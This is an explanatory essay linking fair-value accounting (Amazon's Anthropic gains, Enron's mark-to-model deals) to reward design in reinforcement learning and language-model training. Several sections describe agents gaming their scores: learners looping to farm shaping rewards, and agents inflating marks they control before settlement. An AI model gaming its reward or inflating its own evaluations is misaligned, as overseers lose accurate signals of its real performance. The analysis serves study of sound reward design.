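# Rewarding agents on unrealized, estimated outcomes, and what fair-value accounting teaches

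## Realized, unrealized and estimated outcomes

Rewarding an agent on an unrealized outcome means scoring its work on an estimate of the result before the result has happened. Suppose an agent, such as a salesperson or an AI system, signs a contract today to supply a customer for ten years. If things go as planned, the contract will earn $1 million a year. It would be defensible to credit the agent with nothing this year, because the customer has paid nothing yet, or with $1 million once the first year's profit has come in. The remaining option is to credit the agent with what the whole contract is worth today, which someone must estimate because nobody can observe it.

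A realized outcome is a result that has happened and that people can observe, such as cash received or a prediction that has come true or failed. An unrealized gain is a rise in the estimated value of something whose final result nobody knows yet. A mark is the value that someone assigns to such a thing on a given date. Settlement is when the realized outcome replaces the mark and the agent gains or loses the difference. Companies, banks and investment funds have used marks for decades and have paid people based on them, so accounting is a useful source of evidence about AI agents whose work takes months or years to produce a realized outcome.

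### Cost, fair value and the three levels

The older way to account for the contract is historical cost. A company records an asset at what it paid and, if the asset has a finite life, writes that amount off over the years. *Fair value in financial reporting* (Gwilliam and Jackson, 2007) traces how this became the dominant convention in Britain, the United States and many other countries, after a nineteenth century in which companies valued their assets in various ways. If the asset's price later rises, the company does not record the gain until it sells. A supply contract costs next to nothing to sign, so the company records it at next to nothing and reports profit year by year as it delivers. The amounts not yet recorded can be very large. Amazon's quarterly filing (2026) reported that, at the end of March 2026, customers had committed to about $364 billion of future services, mostly cloud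 computing, that the company had not yet counted as revenue.

Fair value is the price at which a holder could sell an asset in an orderly transaction on the measurement date. Plantin and Tirole (2015), in *Marking to Market versus Taking to Market*, take this definition from IFRS 13, the international fair-value standard. Fair value does not depend on what the holder paid for the asset. Many assets have no price to look up, so standard setters rank valuations by the evidence behind them. The US Financial Accounting Standards Board issued its three-level ranking in September 2006 as SFAS 157, now Topic 820 of its rulebook (ASC 820), and IFRS 13 has the same three levels.

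Amazon's filing contains an example of each level. A Level 1 mark is a quoted price for the identical asset in an active market, so anyone can check it. Amazon's $35.7 billion in money market funds is in this class. A Level 2 mark rests indirectly on observable prices, such as the price of a similar asset, or of the same asset in a market with little trading. Amazon put $86.5 billion of corporate bonds in this class. A Level 3 mark depends on the holder's own assumptions about things nobody can observe. Some of Amazon's long-term contracts to buy energy are Level 3. They have about 15 years left on average, but market data becomes scarce after the first four to six, so Amazon has to make its own assumptions about electricity prices and volatility in later years.

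The energy contracts and the $364 billion of customer contracts are both long-term commitments that Amazon has signed, but it accounts for them differently. It records no revenue from the customer contracts until it performs the service. It revalues the energy contracts over time and records the changes as unrealized gains and losses, which had little effect on its profit in early 2026. Even within one company's accounts, what to credit at signing depends on which rule a contract falls under.

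Where no market price exists, the holder marks to model, which means calculating the mark from assumptions. For the ten-year contract, the holder must assume at least the profit in each year and how much less a dollar counts for each year of delay. If a year's delay reduces a dollar to 90 cents, and the first million counts in full, the contract is worth 1 + 0.9 + 0.9² and so on up to 0.9⁹, or about $6.5 million. If a year's delay reduces a dollar only to 95 cents, the contract is worth $8.0 million, with the same customer, goods and price. An agent whose bonus is a share of the mark would earn 23% more under the second assumption. The energy trader Enron, which collapsed in 2001, booked long contracts at modelled values much like these.

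Accountants usually describe a trade-off between relevance and reliability. A historical cost is reliable but may be too out of date to be useful, while a current value is more relevant but less certain. Gwilliam and Jackson point out that this conflict nearly vanishes in a deep market with low trading costs, because a holder can sell at the year's end and buy back the next day, which British practitioners call "bed and breakfasting". The holder then has a realized price in place of the mark, for the cost of two trades. This suggests a rough test of how much estimation a mark contains, which is whether the holder could turn the asset into cash tomorrow at about that figure. A government bond would pass this test, but the ten-year contract almost certainly would not.

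### Amazon's gain on Anthropic

Unrealized gains can arise without trickery. A recent example is Amazon's stake in Anthropic, the AI company that makes the Claude models. Between 2023 and 2025 Amazon put $8.0 billion into Anthropic's convertible notes, which are loans that the lender can exchange for shares. It later exchanged some of them for nonvoting preferred stock. Amazon's policy is to change the recorded value of that stock when there is a new observed price, typically from a funding round, or when the stock has lost value. In the first quarter of 2026 a new price raised the stock's recorded value by $12.3 billion, and the exchange of notes for stock brought a further gain of $4.5 billion into profit. Amazon (2026) reported the sum, $16.8 billion before tax, in its first-quarter results.

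The gain was far bigger in the next quarter. Amazon's *Net sales increased 20% year-over-year* (2026), its earnings release for April to June, shows net income of $62.6 billion, which included $53.4 billion of pre-tax other income "primarily from our investments in Anthropic". That was nearly twice the $27.5 billion that Amazon's shops, advertising and cloud business together earned in operating income. None of the $53.4 billion was cash, so the cash-flow statement in the same release subtracts it from net income. A quarter later, with no comparable gain, Amazon (2026) reported that net income had fallen to $20.7 billion, although operating income had risen slightly.

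Amazon classed its valuations as Level 3 even though outside investors had paid the higher price for Anthropic shares, because the price a new investor pays for one class of share is only evidence of the value of another class with different rights. For the notes it still held, Amazon also had to estimate when Anthropic might list on a stock exchange and how much to deduct because the notes were hard to sell. These notes carried another $36.3 billion of unrealized gain at the end of March, which accounting rules send to a separate line of shareholders' equity instead of net income. Only the gain on the stock therefore raised Amazon's reported profit, a difference unrelated to how well Anthropic was doing.

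In a 2026 opinion piece for ProMarket, a publication of the University of Chicago's Stigler Center, Hera Hyeonseo Lee traces the accounting treatment of Amazon's Anthropic stock to a 2016 US rule, in force since 2018, under which companies include changes in the value of shareholdings in net income. Lee accepts that Amazon followed the rules and disclosed the gains clearly, but she worries that the gains are not independent of Amazon's own commercial decisions. Amazon both invests in Anthropic and sells it computing power, so those decisions help to raise Anthropic's value, and Amazon then reports the increase as profit. Lee also concedes that incoming investors set the price in each round after their own inquiries. This is an important difference from a case in which the holder picks the number, although the holder still has some influence over the conditions under which investors pick it.

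On 19 November 2026 Anthropic listed its shares at $83 each. Lichtenberg (2026) calculates in *Amazon and Google will own nearly 30% of Anthropic after today's IPO* that Amazon's 1.94 billion shares were worth about $161 billion at that price, against roughly $18 billion invested. The listing is much better evidence of the stake's value than a private funding round, but the gain remains unrealized until Amazon sells.

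### The same quantities in reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning is a way of training a software agent by letting it act and feeding back a number after it does. That number is the reward. The policy is the rule, in practice usually a neural network, that takes the agent's situation and yields its next action. The discount factor, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much a reward counts if it comes one step later, and the training aims at a policy that collects a large discounted sum:

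r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

Here r is the reward at each step and γ is the discount factor. With r at $1 million a year and γ at 0.9, this sum gives the ten-year contract's mark of $6.5 million.

A value estimate is a forecast of the total reward still to come, as opposed to the reward the agent has already received. Either the agent or a separate network trained alongside it makes the forecast. In the textbook *Reinforcement Learning*, Bista (2026) writes V for this estimate and lists "confusing reward with value" first among practical pitfalls.

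The distinction matters a good deal for early scoring, because value estimates let an agent learn before the end of the story and still leave the reward alone. In the method known as temporal-difference learning, the agent compares its old forecast with the reward it has just received plus its discounted forecast from the new situation, and moves the old forecast part of the way towards the total:

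V(s) ← V(s) + α[r + γV(s′) − V(s)]

The symbol s stands for the old situation, s′ for the new one, and α for the size of the step. In the contract example, the forecast at signing is 6.51 (in millions), and the forecast for the nine years after the first is 6.13. If the first year brings in 0.6 instead of 1, the bracket comes to 0.6 + 0.9 × 6.13 − 6.51, or about −0.4, so the forecast for contracts like this one goes down nine years before the contract ends. The agent's reward is only the 0.6 it collected, with nothing added for having forecast 6.51.

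This correction can fail because it uses one forecast to adjust another. One difficulty with neural networks, according to Bista, is that errors can "bootstrap into future errors". Still, each step includes some observed reward, which pulls the estimates towards actual outcomes, however slowly.

Now suppose that the developer gives the agent the forecast value, 6.51, as its reward at signing. Training then reinforces whatever raises the forecast, and a poor first year doesn't change the reward unless someone later corrects for the difference.

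Much of the training of language models relies on an estimate of this second kind. Developers want answers that people would judge to be good, but people are too slow and expensive to judge millions of answers. So developers train a reward model to predict how good an evaluator would judge an output to be. *Sailing by the Stars* (Wu, 2025), a survey of such methods, describes the usual procedure. People compare pairs of answers and pick the one they prefer. The reward model learns to give the preferred answer the higher score, commonly using the Bradley-Terry formula, in which the chance that a person prefers answer A to answer B is 1/(1 + e^(B−A)), where A and B are the answers' scores. An answer that scores one point higher then has a 73% chance of being preferred, and one that scores two points higher has an 88% chance. Developers then train the language model, which is the policy, on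 the reward model's scores.

In accounting, a reward model's score most closely resembles a mark to model, because a calculation replaces a judgement that nobody has made. New human comparisons can correct the reward model, but only if the developers collect them. Until then, its errors are part of the reward and can train the agent toward the wrong behaviour, even if nobody intends it.

Wu also covers rewards that are closer to observation, which come from fixed rules, such as a check on an answer's accuracy, or from tools that run a program's tests. A passed test is a realized outcome if the question is whether the code passes that test, but it is only an estimate, and perhaps not a very good one, of whether the code will serve its users for five years. The field's vocabulary can mislead. An "outcome reward model" scores a finished answer as a whole and a "process reward model" scores the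 intermediate steps of the reasoning, but neither measures what happens after someone acts on the answer.

### Why anyone scores early

Final results often arrive too late to be used for rewarding an agent. The full result of a ten-year contract is known only after ten years, by which time the salesperson has moved on and the AI system is obsolete. Plantin and Tirole build their model around this problem. An agent chooses a project, a market signal about it arrives, and the investors must then settle the agent's reward before the project pays off. They give several reasons why the reward cannot wait. The agent may need the money now, or the firm may have to decide whether to replace the agent or whether to hand over the next project. The last two reasons apply with little change to a developer who must choose which version of an AI system to train further or put to use.

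Final results are also noisy. If contracts succeed 50% of the time under a mediocre agent and 60% of the time under a good one, it takes about 190 finished contracts to tell that an agent is better than mediocre, with a 5% risk of a false alarm and an 80% chance of spotting a good agent. Few people sign that many contracts when each lasts ten years. A reasonably good mark that responds to the quality of each decision could identify a good agent with far fewer contracts.

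It can also be hard to tell how much of a result is due to the person or agent being rewarded. Gwilliam and Jackson give the example of oil companies, whose stocks of oil gained value as crude rose from under $25 a barrel in September 2003 to $78 in July 2006. It is unclear how much of that gain their managers brought about. The problem is harder for an AI agent that takes thousands of actions before a single result comes in, because credit for that result has to be divided among all of them. Scores given along the way at least apply to particular actions.

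Early scoring has a price even when everyone is honest, and Plantin and Tirole put it into a formula. The investors pay a full bonus, of size 1, if the market signal clears a bar σ. If the signal falls short but the agent says that the project is good, they may ask for a sale to prove it. The expected cost of this contract is:

pβ + [1 − F_l(σ)] + p·x·F_h(σ)·c_h

The first term is what motivating the agent would cost if the investors could see the final payoff in time. Here p is the chance that a diligent agent picks a good project, and β measures how tempting it is to slack. The second term is the expected cost of paying for luck, given by the chance that a bad project clears the bar. If that chance is 15%, the investors lose 0.15 of a full bonus on average. The third term is the expected cost of proof. It multiplies the chance of a good project by the chance F_h(σ) that the market underrates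 it, the chance x that the investors ask for a sale, and the cost c_h of selling. Raising the bar reduces the payment for luck but leaves more good projects in need of a costly sale. No setting of the bar eliminates both costs unless the signal is perfect or selling is free.

### Pay and training reward

Accounting evidence comes from people, and a bonus affects a person differently from the way reward affects a model in training. A salesperson already has her own aims, such as paying a mortgage or running the department. A bonus gives her a reason to serve the company's aims too, but she can ignore it if she thinks the plan is foolish. Reward in training changes what the model is disposed to do. The learning algorithm uses scores to adjust the model's parameters so that outputs like those that scored well become more likely. This works even if the model doesn't want the reward or know that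 it exists.

Mistakes therefore last longer in training. A salesperson has no reason to keep chasing a bad bonus after the company drops it, but a model keeps the dispositions that a bad reward produced until further training changes them. This difference also limits which evidence from accounting applies to models. Evidence that a certain kind of valuation gives high scores to the wrong actions should carry over fairly well, because it would hold for any process that selects for high scores. Evidence about how managers respond to the prospect of losing money or their jobs depends on motives that a model in training may not have, so it can suggest hypotheses, but they would need to be tested on models.

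## When early scoring is harmless, and what breaks it

A firm can pay an agent on marks that are badly wrong and still leave it with the incentives it would have had if everyone had waited for the realized outcome. The firm has to pay for every rise in the mark, charge for every fall, and carry on until there is nothing left to estimate. The reward in each period is then the cash that came in plus the change in the mark:

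rewardₜ = Cₜ + Mₜ − Mₜ₋₁

Here C is the cash received in period t and M is the mark at the end of it. When we add up the rewards over the project's life, every mark along the way appears twice, first with a plus sign and one period later with a minus sign. These cancel, which leaves:

total reward = total cash + final mark − opening mark

The mark is zero before the project exists and zero again after the last payment arrives. The changes in the mark therefore cancel out (a telescoping sum), and the total reward equals the total cash.

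Suppose a firm marks a new project at 100 and the project eventually pays 60, in two instalments:

| Date | Cash | Mark | Change in mark | Reward | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signing | 0 | 100 | +100 | +100 | 100 |
| Year 1 | 0 | 100 | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| Year 2 | 0 | 80 | −20 | −20 | 80 |
| Year 3 | 30 | 40 | −40 | −10 | 70 |
| Year 4 | 30 | 0 | −40 | −10 | 60 |

The agent receives 40 too much at signing and gives it back over the next four years. If the firm had marked the project at 1,000, the agent would have gained and lost far more along the way and still finished with 60. If the firm had marked it at zero throughout, the agent would have received 30 in year 3 and 30 in year 4.

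### Interest on the mark

The table gives equal weight to a reward today and a reward in four years. If the agent prefers earlier rewards, plain changes in the mark no longer cancel out. Suppose an agent with a discount factor of 0.9 puts a false mark of 100 on an asset, and the firm reverses it five periods later. The agent gains 100 now and loses 100 × 0.9⁵, or 59 in today's terms, so it comes out 41 ahead, as it would with an interest-free loan of 100.

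The solution is to charge the interest, and accountants have a measure that does so. Schultze and Weiler (2010), in *Goodwill accounting and performance measurement*, build it from two definitions. The first is the clean-surplus relation, under which every change in an asset's book value (its mark in the accounts) passes through income unless it is a payment to or from the owners. Income is therefore the cash paid out, D, plus the change in book value, B. The second definition is residual income, which is income minus interest at rate r on the book value at the start of the period. Putting the two together gives:

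RIₜ = Dₜ + Bₜ − (1 + r)Bₜ₋₁

If we discount each year's residual income at the same rate r, each book value cancels against the following year's charge. The discounted residual incomes then have the same sum as the discounted cash flows, which is the project's net present value. Accountants call this the Preinreich-Lücke theorem, after papers by Preinreich (1937) and Lücke (1955).

A discount factor of 0.9 corresponds to annual interest of 11.1%, so the agent with the false mark of 100 would pay 11.1 in each of the five years. Those payments are worth 41 today, exactly what the agent had gained.

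The interim marks can take any values, or be left out entirely. Penman, in *On comparing Cash Flow and Accrual Accounting Models*, points out that valuing a company by its discounted cash flows is the residual-income method applied to accounts that record only cash.

### The same result in reinforcement learning

Researchers in reinforcement learning came to this algebra through a different problem. When the only reward lies at a distant goal, a learner may wander for a long time before it finds any reward, so designers add smaller rewards along the way. This is called reward shaping, and it can go badly wrong. In 1998 Randløv and Alstrøm rewarded a learner for riding a bicycle towards a goal but did not penalize it for riding away, so it rode in circles around its starting point.

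Klassen's lecture slides *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (2016) illustrate the problem with a small numerical example. Each move loses 1 point, reaching the goal earns 100, and the designer adds a bonus of 3 for each move in the right direction. A step forward now earns 2 points and a step back loses 1, so the agent can go back and forth forever, gaining 1 point per round trip, without ever reaching the goal.

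Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, the paper that the slides explain, solved the problem by attaching a number Φ(s), the potential, to every situation s. The extra reward for moving from s to s′ is:

F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

In Klassen's example, the potential rises by 3 with each step towards the goal. A step forward still earns 2, but a step back now loses 4, so a round trip loses 2, which equals the true penalty for two moves.

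Over N steps, the discounted extra rewards telescope to γᴺΦ(s_N) − Φ(s₀). The second term is the potential of the starting situation, which the agent cannot change. The first term shrinks towards zero if the process never ends and the potentials are bounded. Every policy's total therefore changes by the same amount, so the best policy stays the best.

This is the same sum as in residual income. If we write γ for 1/(1 + r) and multiply the formula for residual income by γ, we get:

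γRIₜ = γDₜ + [γBₜ − Bₜ₋₁]

The bracketed term is F with book value as the potential. The extra γ appears only because accountants count from the end of the year, while the reinforcement-learning formula is written from the start of the step.

A potential doesn't have to be accurate. *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) takes advantage of this by estimating the potential with a model that interprets images and text. The model's errors cannot change the ranking of policies, as long as the potential is zero wherever an episode ends. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Bahrpeyma, 2026) states a converse that Ng and colleagues also proved: apart from rescaling the whole reward, no other bonus that depends only on the step taken is guaranteed to be safe in every environment.

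### Ending before settlement

Most training episodes and most jobs end. *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (Grześ, 2017) shows that the leftover term γᴺΦ(s_N) can then reverse the agent's preferences, because the agent's actions determine its final state. In one example, the agent can reach either an ending with a reward of 0 and a potential of 1,000, or one with a reward of 100 and a potential of 10. With γ = 0.9, it scores 900 for the first and 109 for the second. It wrongly prefers the ending with no reward at any γ above 10/99, or about 0.1.

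Grześ's solution is to set the potential to zero wherever an episode stops, even if only because time ran out. Cancelling only the last shaping reward would not be enough, because the agent would keep whatever it had gained from the earlier ones.

If the agent in the project marked at 100 leaves after year 1 and the firm makes no further charge, the agent keeps 100 for something that pays 60. If the firm instead sets the mark to zero when the agent leaves, the agent ends with nothing, since no cash has arrived yet. The agent then has no reason to inflate the mark, but also no reason to sign good long contracts that pay after it has gone. An agent that leaves before its projects end gets the same total under this rule as it would if the firm counted only cash. To reward the agent for the real result, the firm must keep the agent's account open after it leaves, which is the purpose of holding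 back part of a bonus.

*Exploiting Multiple Abstractions in Episodic RL via Reward Shaping* (2023) describes a similar problem in training. If the only real reward is at the goal and the final potential is zero, every failed attempt from the same start gets the same total, however close it came to the goal. The paper's method therefore doesn't force the final potentials to zero, which speeds up learning but loses the guarantee of an identical policy.

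### Losses nobody charges

Suppose the firm pays the agent 10% of each year's reward when it is positive and charges nothing when it is negative. The agent gets 10 for the project at signing and keeps it, although 10% of the final 60 is only 6. As in the bicycle problem, the agent can earn even more from a repeated cycle of gains and losses. If the mark rises by 20 one year and falls by 20 the next, the agent earns 2 every second year from an asset that has not changed.

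Losses can also disappear through bookkeeping. Suppose a firm's old model closes the year with a mark of 100 and a new model opens the next year at 60. If the firm measures the next change from 60, it never deducts the missing 40 from the agent's reward. Marks may change as models improve, but the firm has to open each period with the mark that closed the last one. Bahrpeyma describes a similar error in learning programs that store past steps and score them again later. If a program keeps the old potential for the situation the agent left but uses a new one for the situation it entered, the terms no longer cancel.

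Ordinary company accounts do not always satisfy clean surplus either. Amazon's unrealized gain on its Anthropic notes bypassed net income, so a bonus based on net income would not have reflected that gain or any later fall recorded the same way.

### Different discount rates

Charging interest works only if the agent discounts the future at the rate the firm charges. Schultze and Weiler add that the agent's time horizon must match the project's. If the agent in the earlier example of a false mark of 100 has a discount factor of 0.8 and pays 11.1% interest, it still comes out 37 ahead, because it gives less weight than the firm does to charges years away.

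Reichelstein (1997), in *Investment Decisions and Managerial Performance Evaluation*, shows that residual income leads a manager to accept every project with a positive net present value and no others. If the manager and the owner have the same discount rate, the rule for writing down the asset can be almost anything, just as the potential can be. But an owner often doesn't know how impatient a manager is, and if the manager's rate might lie anywhere in a range, the choice of rule matters. Rogerson (1997), in *Intertemporal Cost Allocation and Managerial Investment Incentives*, finds that exactly one way of spreading an investment's cost over the years always leads the manager to invest the right amount.

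Suppose a project costs 100 and pays 22 after one year and 108.9 after two. At 10% interest, its net present value is 10. If the firm writes off 50 a year, residual income is −38 in the first year and 53.9 in the second, so a manager who expects to leave after a year will turn the project down.

Now suppose that the firm charges each year in proportion to the cash it brings in, so the charges are 20 and then 99, including interest. Residual income becomes 2 and then 9.9. The discounted total is still 10, but the project looks good in both years, so even a very impatient manager accepts it. The owner has to know how the cash will be spread over time, but not how much there will be, and the manager can no longer have any say over the marks.

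### Decisions taken on the interim score

Settlement corrects a score, but it cannot always undo decisions people based on that score. Suppose a second agent signs a project that it honestly marks at 70 and that later pays 70. After a year the first agent leads by 100 to 70, and the firm promotes it. Three years later the first agent's score has fallen to 60, but it has already had three years of higher pay and larger projects. A developer who deletes the version of an AI system with the lower interim score faces the same problem. This can happen even if neither agent cheats, because the highest mark tends to be an overestimate.

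Bahrpeyma's statement of the theorem for changing potentials assumes that shaping leaves the environment's responses to the agent's actions unchanged. Promoting or deleting an agent based on its mark breaks this assumption, because the mark then affects the agent's future and is no longer just an extra number in the reward.

### What control over the mark is worth

An agent that can influence its own mark gains from doing so only if it keeps something that settlement doesn't take back. This could be credit for a mark that hasn't settled when it leaves, a bonus that is never reclaimed, interest it is never charged for being paid early, or a promotion. If settlement takes all of these back, the agent ends up with the same total whatever mark it reports. Making a bad deal or wasting effort to inflate the mark would then leave it worse off.

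*Efficient Capital Markets, Inefficient Firms* (Stein, 1989) shows why agents may inflate their results even when everyone knows they do it and corrects for it. Sharp evaluators may therefore not be an adequate substitute for full settlement.

In Stein's model, investors use a company's earnings to estimate its long-run earning power, which they cannot observe. Managers can secretly raise this year's earnings by an amount b, for example by spending less time with clients, but this lowers next year's earnings by c(b). The first dollar borrowed this way costs 1 + r dollars next year, where r is a fair rate of interest. Each further dollar costs more, so the borrowing destroys value. Investors are not fooled, because they know how much managers will borrow and subtract it from the earnings they see.

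The managers still borrow, because a manager who stopped would lose out. Investors would subtract the usual amount anyway and conclude that the company was weaker than it is. Borrowing settles at the point where:

c′(b) = [(1 + r)/(1 − π)] × [1 + πα/r]

The left side is what the last borrowed dollar costs next year. On the right, π is the share of their stock that managers sell at today's price, and α is how much investors raise their forecast of yearly earnings for each extra dollar they see today. With r at 10%, π at 10% and α at 0.2, the right side is 1.47. Managers give up $1.47 next year to show one more dollar now, so they would reject a hidden investment returning 40%, even though the owners would accept any return above 10%.

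π is the share of the managers' reward that settlement never affects. If it is zero, the right side falls to 1 + r and nobody borrows. More informative earnings make the problem worse because investors react to them more strongly. Raising α from 0.2 to 0.5 increases the cost that managers will accept from $1.47 to $1.83. An evaluator who is right on average can still give agents a reason to do harm if they can profit from the evaluation early and hide what they did to improve it.

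Stein's argument is a model, and he admits that it is hard to test because managers are most likely to cut the investments that accounts do not show clearly. He offers one suggestive case, the chipmaker Analog Devices, which at first carried its stakes in start-ups at cost, so their losses did not reduce its reported profit. In 1985 a change in accounting standards brought those losses into its accounts, where they averaged 18% of profits over three years. Its new investment in start-ups fell from $9.7 million in 1984 to $4.5 million in 1986, while its own research spending kept growing. The rule did not change the start-ups' prospects, though a single company could have had other reasons to cut back.

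### What happens during learning

The shaping theorem concerns which policy is best over the full horizon. Bahrpeyma stresses that it does not determine what a learner does before finding that policy. For a simple learner that keeps a table of value estimates, adding potential-based rewards has the same effect as filling the table with the potentials at the start, a result Bahrpeyma credits to Wiewiora (2003). The learner therefore gets a head start if the marks are good, but begins with wrong estimates if they are false. Klassen notes that if the potential were exactly the true value of each situation, the learner would have nothing left to estimate.

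A learner can take a long time to correct a wrong initial estimate. Suppose it starts by valuing one type of project at 100 when the true value is 60, and another type at its true value of 70. It always picks the type with the higher estimate, and after each settlement it moves that estimate a tenth of the way towards the outcome. It will choose the worse type 14 times before it switches. If each project takes four years and the learner does them one after another, it will spend 56 years on the worse type, even though the scoring rule is harmless according to the theorem.

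In theory, adding the same constant to every potential should not change which policy is best. But Bahrpeyma reports that Müller and Kudenko (2025), in *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, found that such a shift made shaping measurably more effective in deep neural networks.

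## Enron: booking a contract's whole value at the start

Enron, a gas pipeline company formed by a merger in 1985, came to record a contract's estimated lifetime profit on the day it signed. In June 1991 it told the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which oversees the accounts of listed US companies, that it intended to mark its natural gas trades to market. According to Gwilliam and Jackson, Enron argued that trading gas futures was much like trading securities futures and deserved the same accounting. Jeffrey Skilling, later Enron's chief executive, led the lobbying, and two large audit firms, Arthur Andersen and Ernst & Young, wrote in support.

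According to the Senate Governmental Affairs Committee's October 2002 report, *Financial Oversight of Enron*, the SEC's staff suggested that Enron publish marked results alongside its traditional ones until it was clearer how reliable the marks were. Enron resisted and assured them that the marks would not depend much on subjective judgement. On 30 January 1992 the SEC's chief accountant wrote that his office would not object to the method, on the understanding that Enron would use objective market data. The SEC had no procedure for checking that Enron did so.

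Enron then extended the method to electricity, coal, paper and pulp, and its stakes in other companies, apparently without asking the SEC again. By the end of 2000 it used the method for about 35% of its assets, or $22.8 billion of $65.5 billion. Most of these were ordinary trading contracts, and Enron also had $19.9 billion of similar liabilities. Neal Batson, the court-appointed bankruptcy examiner, did not criticize the valuations of everyday trading contracts, but he had not hired valuation experts to test them. According to the Senate committee's report, unrealized trading gains made up more than half of Enron's $1.41 billion pre-tax profit for 2000.

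### Profit without cash

Booking a contract's whole value at signing leaves little profit to report later. Suppose a company signs the earlier ten-year contract, marked at $6.5 million, on the last day of December. It reports the whole $6.5 million as profit for that year and only about $0.6 million, the interest on the mark, for the next. The company then has to sign new contracts worth $5.9 million just to repeat the first year's profit, or $6.9 million if investors expect growth of 15%.

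Enron was under this kind of pressure. Nick Perry, a former board member of Enron Europe, recalls in Energy Risk's *Charting the legacy* (2011) that the company insisted on growing 15% a year, and that most of its earnings came from long-term deals it had booked as profit long before any cash arrived. In Brazil, for example, Enron booked $65 million in the second half of 1999 on a contract to supply gas to a power station in which it held a majority stake. Neither the power station nor the pipeline that would supply it was finished.

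A gap between profit and cash is a useful warning to outsiders, and some analysts asked about Enron's. Enron responded by raising cash that looked as if it came from trading. In a "prepay", it promised to deliver gas or oil later to an entity that a bank had set up, and received the bank's money at once. Enron and the bank then signed another contract that cancelled the risk of price changes. The combined deal was a loan, because Enron received cash immediately and owed a fixed sum plus interest later.

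Prepays supplied $1.5 billion of the $3.0 billion of operating funds that Enron reported for 2000. The money tended to arrive just days before a quarter ended. Enron reported that its operating funds covered its interest and similar costs about four times over. The Senate Governmental Affairs Committee's *Accounting Treatment of Prepays; Effect of Enron's Financial Statement* puts the figure at 2.4 times when the prepays are counted as loans. Comparing estimated values with cash is therefore a weaker check than it seems if the agent can also borrow and report the loan as income.

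### The Blockbuster contract

In April 2000 Enron's broadband division signed a 20-year contract with Blockbuster, then the largest US video retailer, to send films to customers' homes on demand. Blockbuster would get the digital rights from the studios, and Enron would stream the films and bill the customers. The SEC's 2003 *Complaint* against two of the division's executives alleges that Enron did not have the technology to do this over its network. Blockbuster did not have the right to distribute new films over the internet, and warned Enron that getting that right could take years.

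The division had told the public to expect a loss of $60 million for 2000. Kevin Howard, the division's finance chief, pleaded guilty in 2009. According to the Department of Justice's *United States v. Kevin Howard*, he admitted in his plea that he and his colleagues knew they would miss the target by a wide margin without a large deal, and so looked for a way to book some of the contract's future earnings immediately.

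Andersen appraised the contract at between $120 million and $150 million. It assumed how many households would sign up, worked out the resulting cash flows, and discounted them at 31% to 34% a year. Such high rates don't make a forecast of customers any better founded. At these rates, a dollar due in ten years counts for only five to seven cents. Compared with an ordinary rate of 10%, they amount to assuming that the business has roughly a one-in-six chance of failing each year, but a venture without technology or films might never start.

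Enron also needed a buyer. In December 2000 it put the contract into a joint venture with nCube, a small video technology company, and an investment fund that Enron controlled. It then sold a 45% interest for $57 million to an entity that CIBC, a Canadian bank, had created and funded. The price implied a value of about $127 million for the whole contract, well within Andersen's range. Enron kept the right to all future proceeds from the interest it had sold through a side contract called a total return swap. It booked a profit of $53 million, and the division reported a $60 million loss, in line with its target.

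The accounting rules allowed this only if the outside investors had money at risk. Howard admitted that nCube understood it would not lose money, and that he kept Andersen from learning that nCube planned to leave early. The SEC alleged that Enron also orally promised CIBC that the bank would lose nothing. In a separate case against CIBC, the SEC alleged that the bank's return was limited, like a lender's, to its original stake plus a yield that was generally 15%. The $57 million was therefore not evidence of what an independent buyer thought the contract was worth.

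By then Blockbuster could end the contract, because Enron had missed a December deadline for signing up four regional telephone companies. According to the SEC, the division's senior executives discussed this risk daily. One day before the joint venture closed, a lawyer working on an extension of the deadline wrote that he expected the contract to end within two months anyway, and it ended on 9 March 2001.

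Enron should have cut the mark to zero but raised it instead. It announced plans to talk to other companies about delivering films, games, television and music. Gwilliam and Jackson report that on this basis Enron wrote up its swap by $58 million, sold the swap to another entity in much the same way, and booked the increase as profit. No contracts followed, and by late summer Enron had decided to close the business. It had reported $111 million of profit in two quarters from a contract that, according to the Department of Justice's *Federal Jury Convicts Enron Broadband Executive Kevin Howard* (2006), generated no revenue for the division. The criminal case against Howard ended when he pleaded guilty to one count of falsifying records. He received a year's probation and a $25,000 fine.

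### Eli Lilly, JEDI and the missing losses

Enron repeated the method in February 2001, when it announced a 15-year, $1.3 billion agreement to manage energy for the drugmaker Eli Lilly. KPMG Consulting valued Enron's interest at $39.7 million by estimating how much energy Eli Lilly would save and discounting Enron's share at about 8.4%. Enron transferred the interest for $38 million but again used a swap to keep the gains and losses. The transfer accounted for all but $2 million of the $40 million profit that Enron's energy services segment reported that quarter.

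The weak point here was the discount rate, which was close to what a fairly safe company pays to borrow, as if the only risk were that somebody might fail to pay. Batson objected that the appraiser had in effect treated a computer simulation of the savings as removing the risk that they would not appear. A dollar due in year 15 was worth about 30 cents at KPMG's rate, but would have been worth between one and two cents at the rates Andersen used for Blockbuster. A client that can choose how to describe a project's risk can greatly influence the project's mark, even if every later step of the calculation is correct.

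Enron recorded gains on its own stock but left out a later loss. It owned half of JEDI, an investment partnership that marked its holdings to market, and counted its share of JEDI's gains as profit. JEDI's holdings included 12 million Enron shares, so when Enron's stock rose in the first quarter of 2000, Enron reported $126 million of profit from the rise. Accounting rules normally forbid a company to profit from its own stock in this way. Enron then apparently decided to stop recording such gains, perhaps under pressure from Andersen. When the stock fell in the first quarter of 2001, Enron left out a loss of about $90 million on the grounds that it no longer recorded the gains.

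Changes in a mark cancel out over time only if the falls are counted as well as the rises. Enron also failed to count the falls in its retail energy business. According to the Senate committee's report, in spring 2001 the company merged that unit's trading risks into its much larger wholesale division, which hid significant losses on contracts it had marked too high. After the bankruptcy, Enron got the court's permission to abandon 700 of the retail contracts as burdensome.

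### How Enron paid its staff

There is little evidence for the common claim that Enron paid its dealmakers a share of each contract's projected value at closing. The Senate committee's report states that lower-level employees received bonuses based on the full marked value of the deals they completed, but it relies on an interview with one former employee, Margaret Ceconi, and an article in the *Houston Chronicle*. The report gives no bonus formula and no record of how much anyone received for a particular contract.

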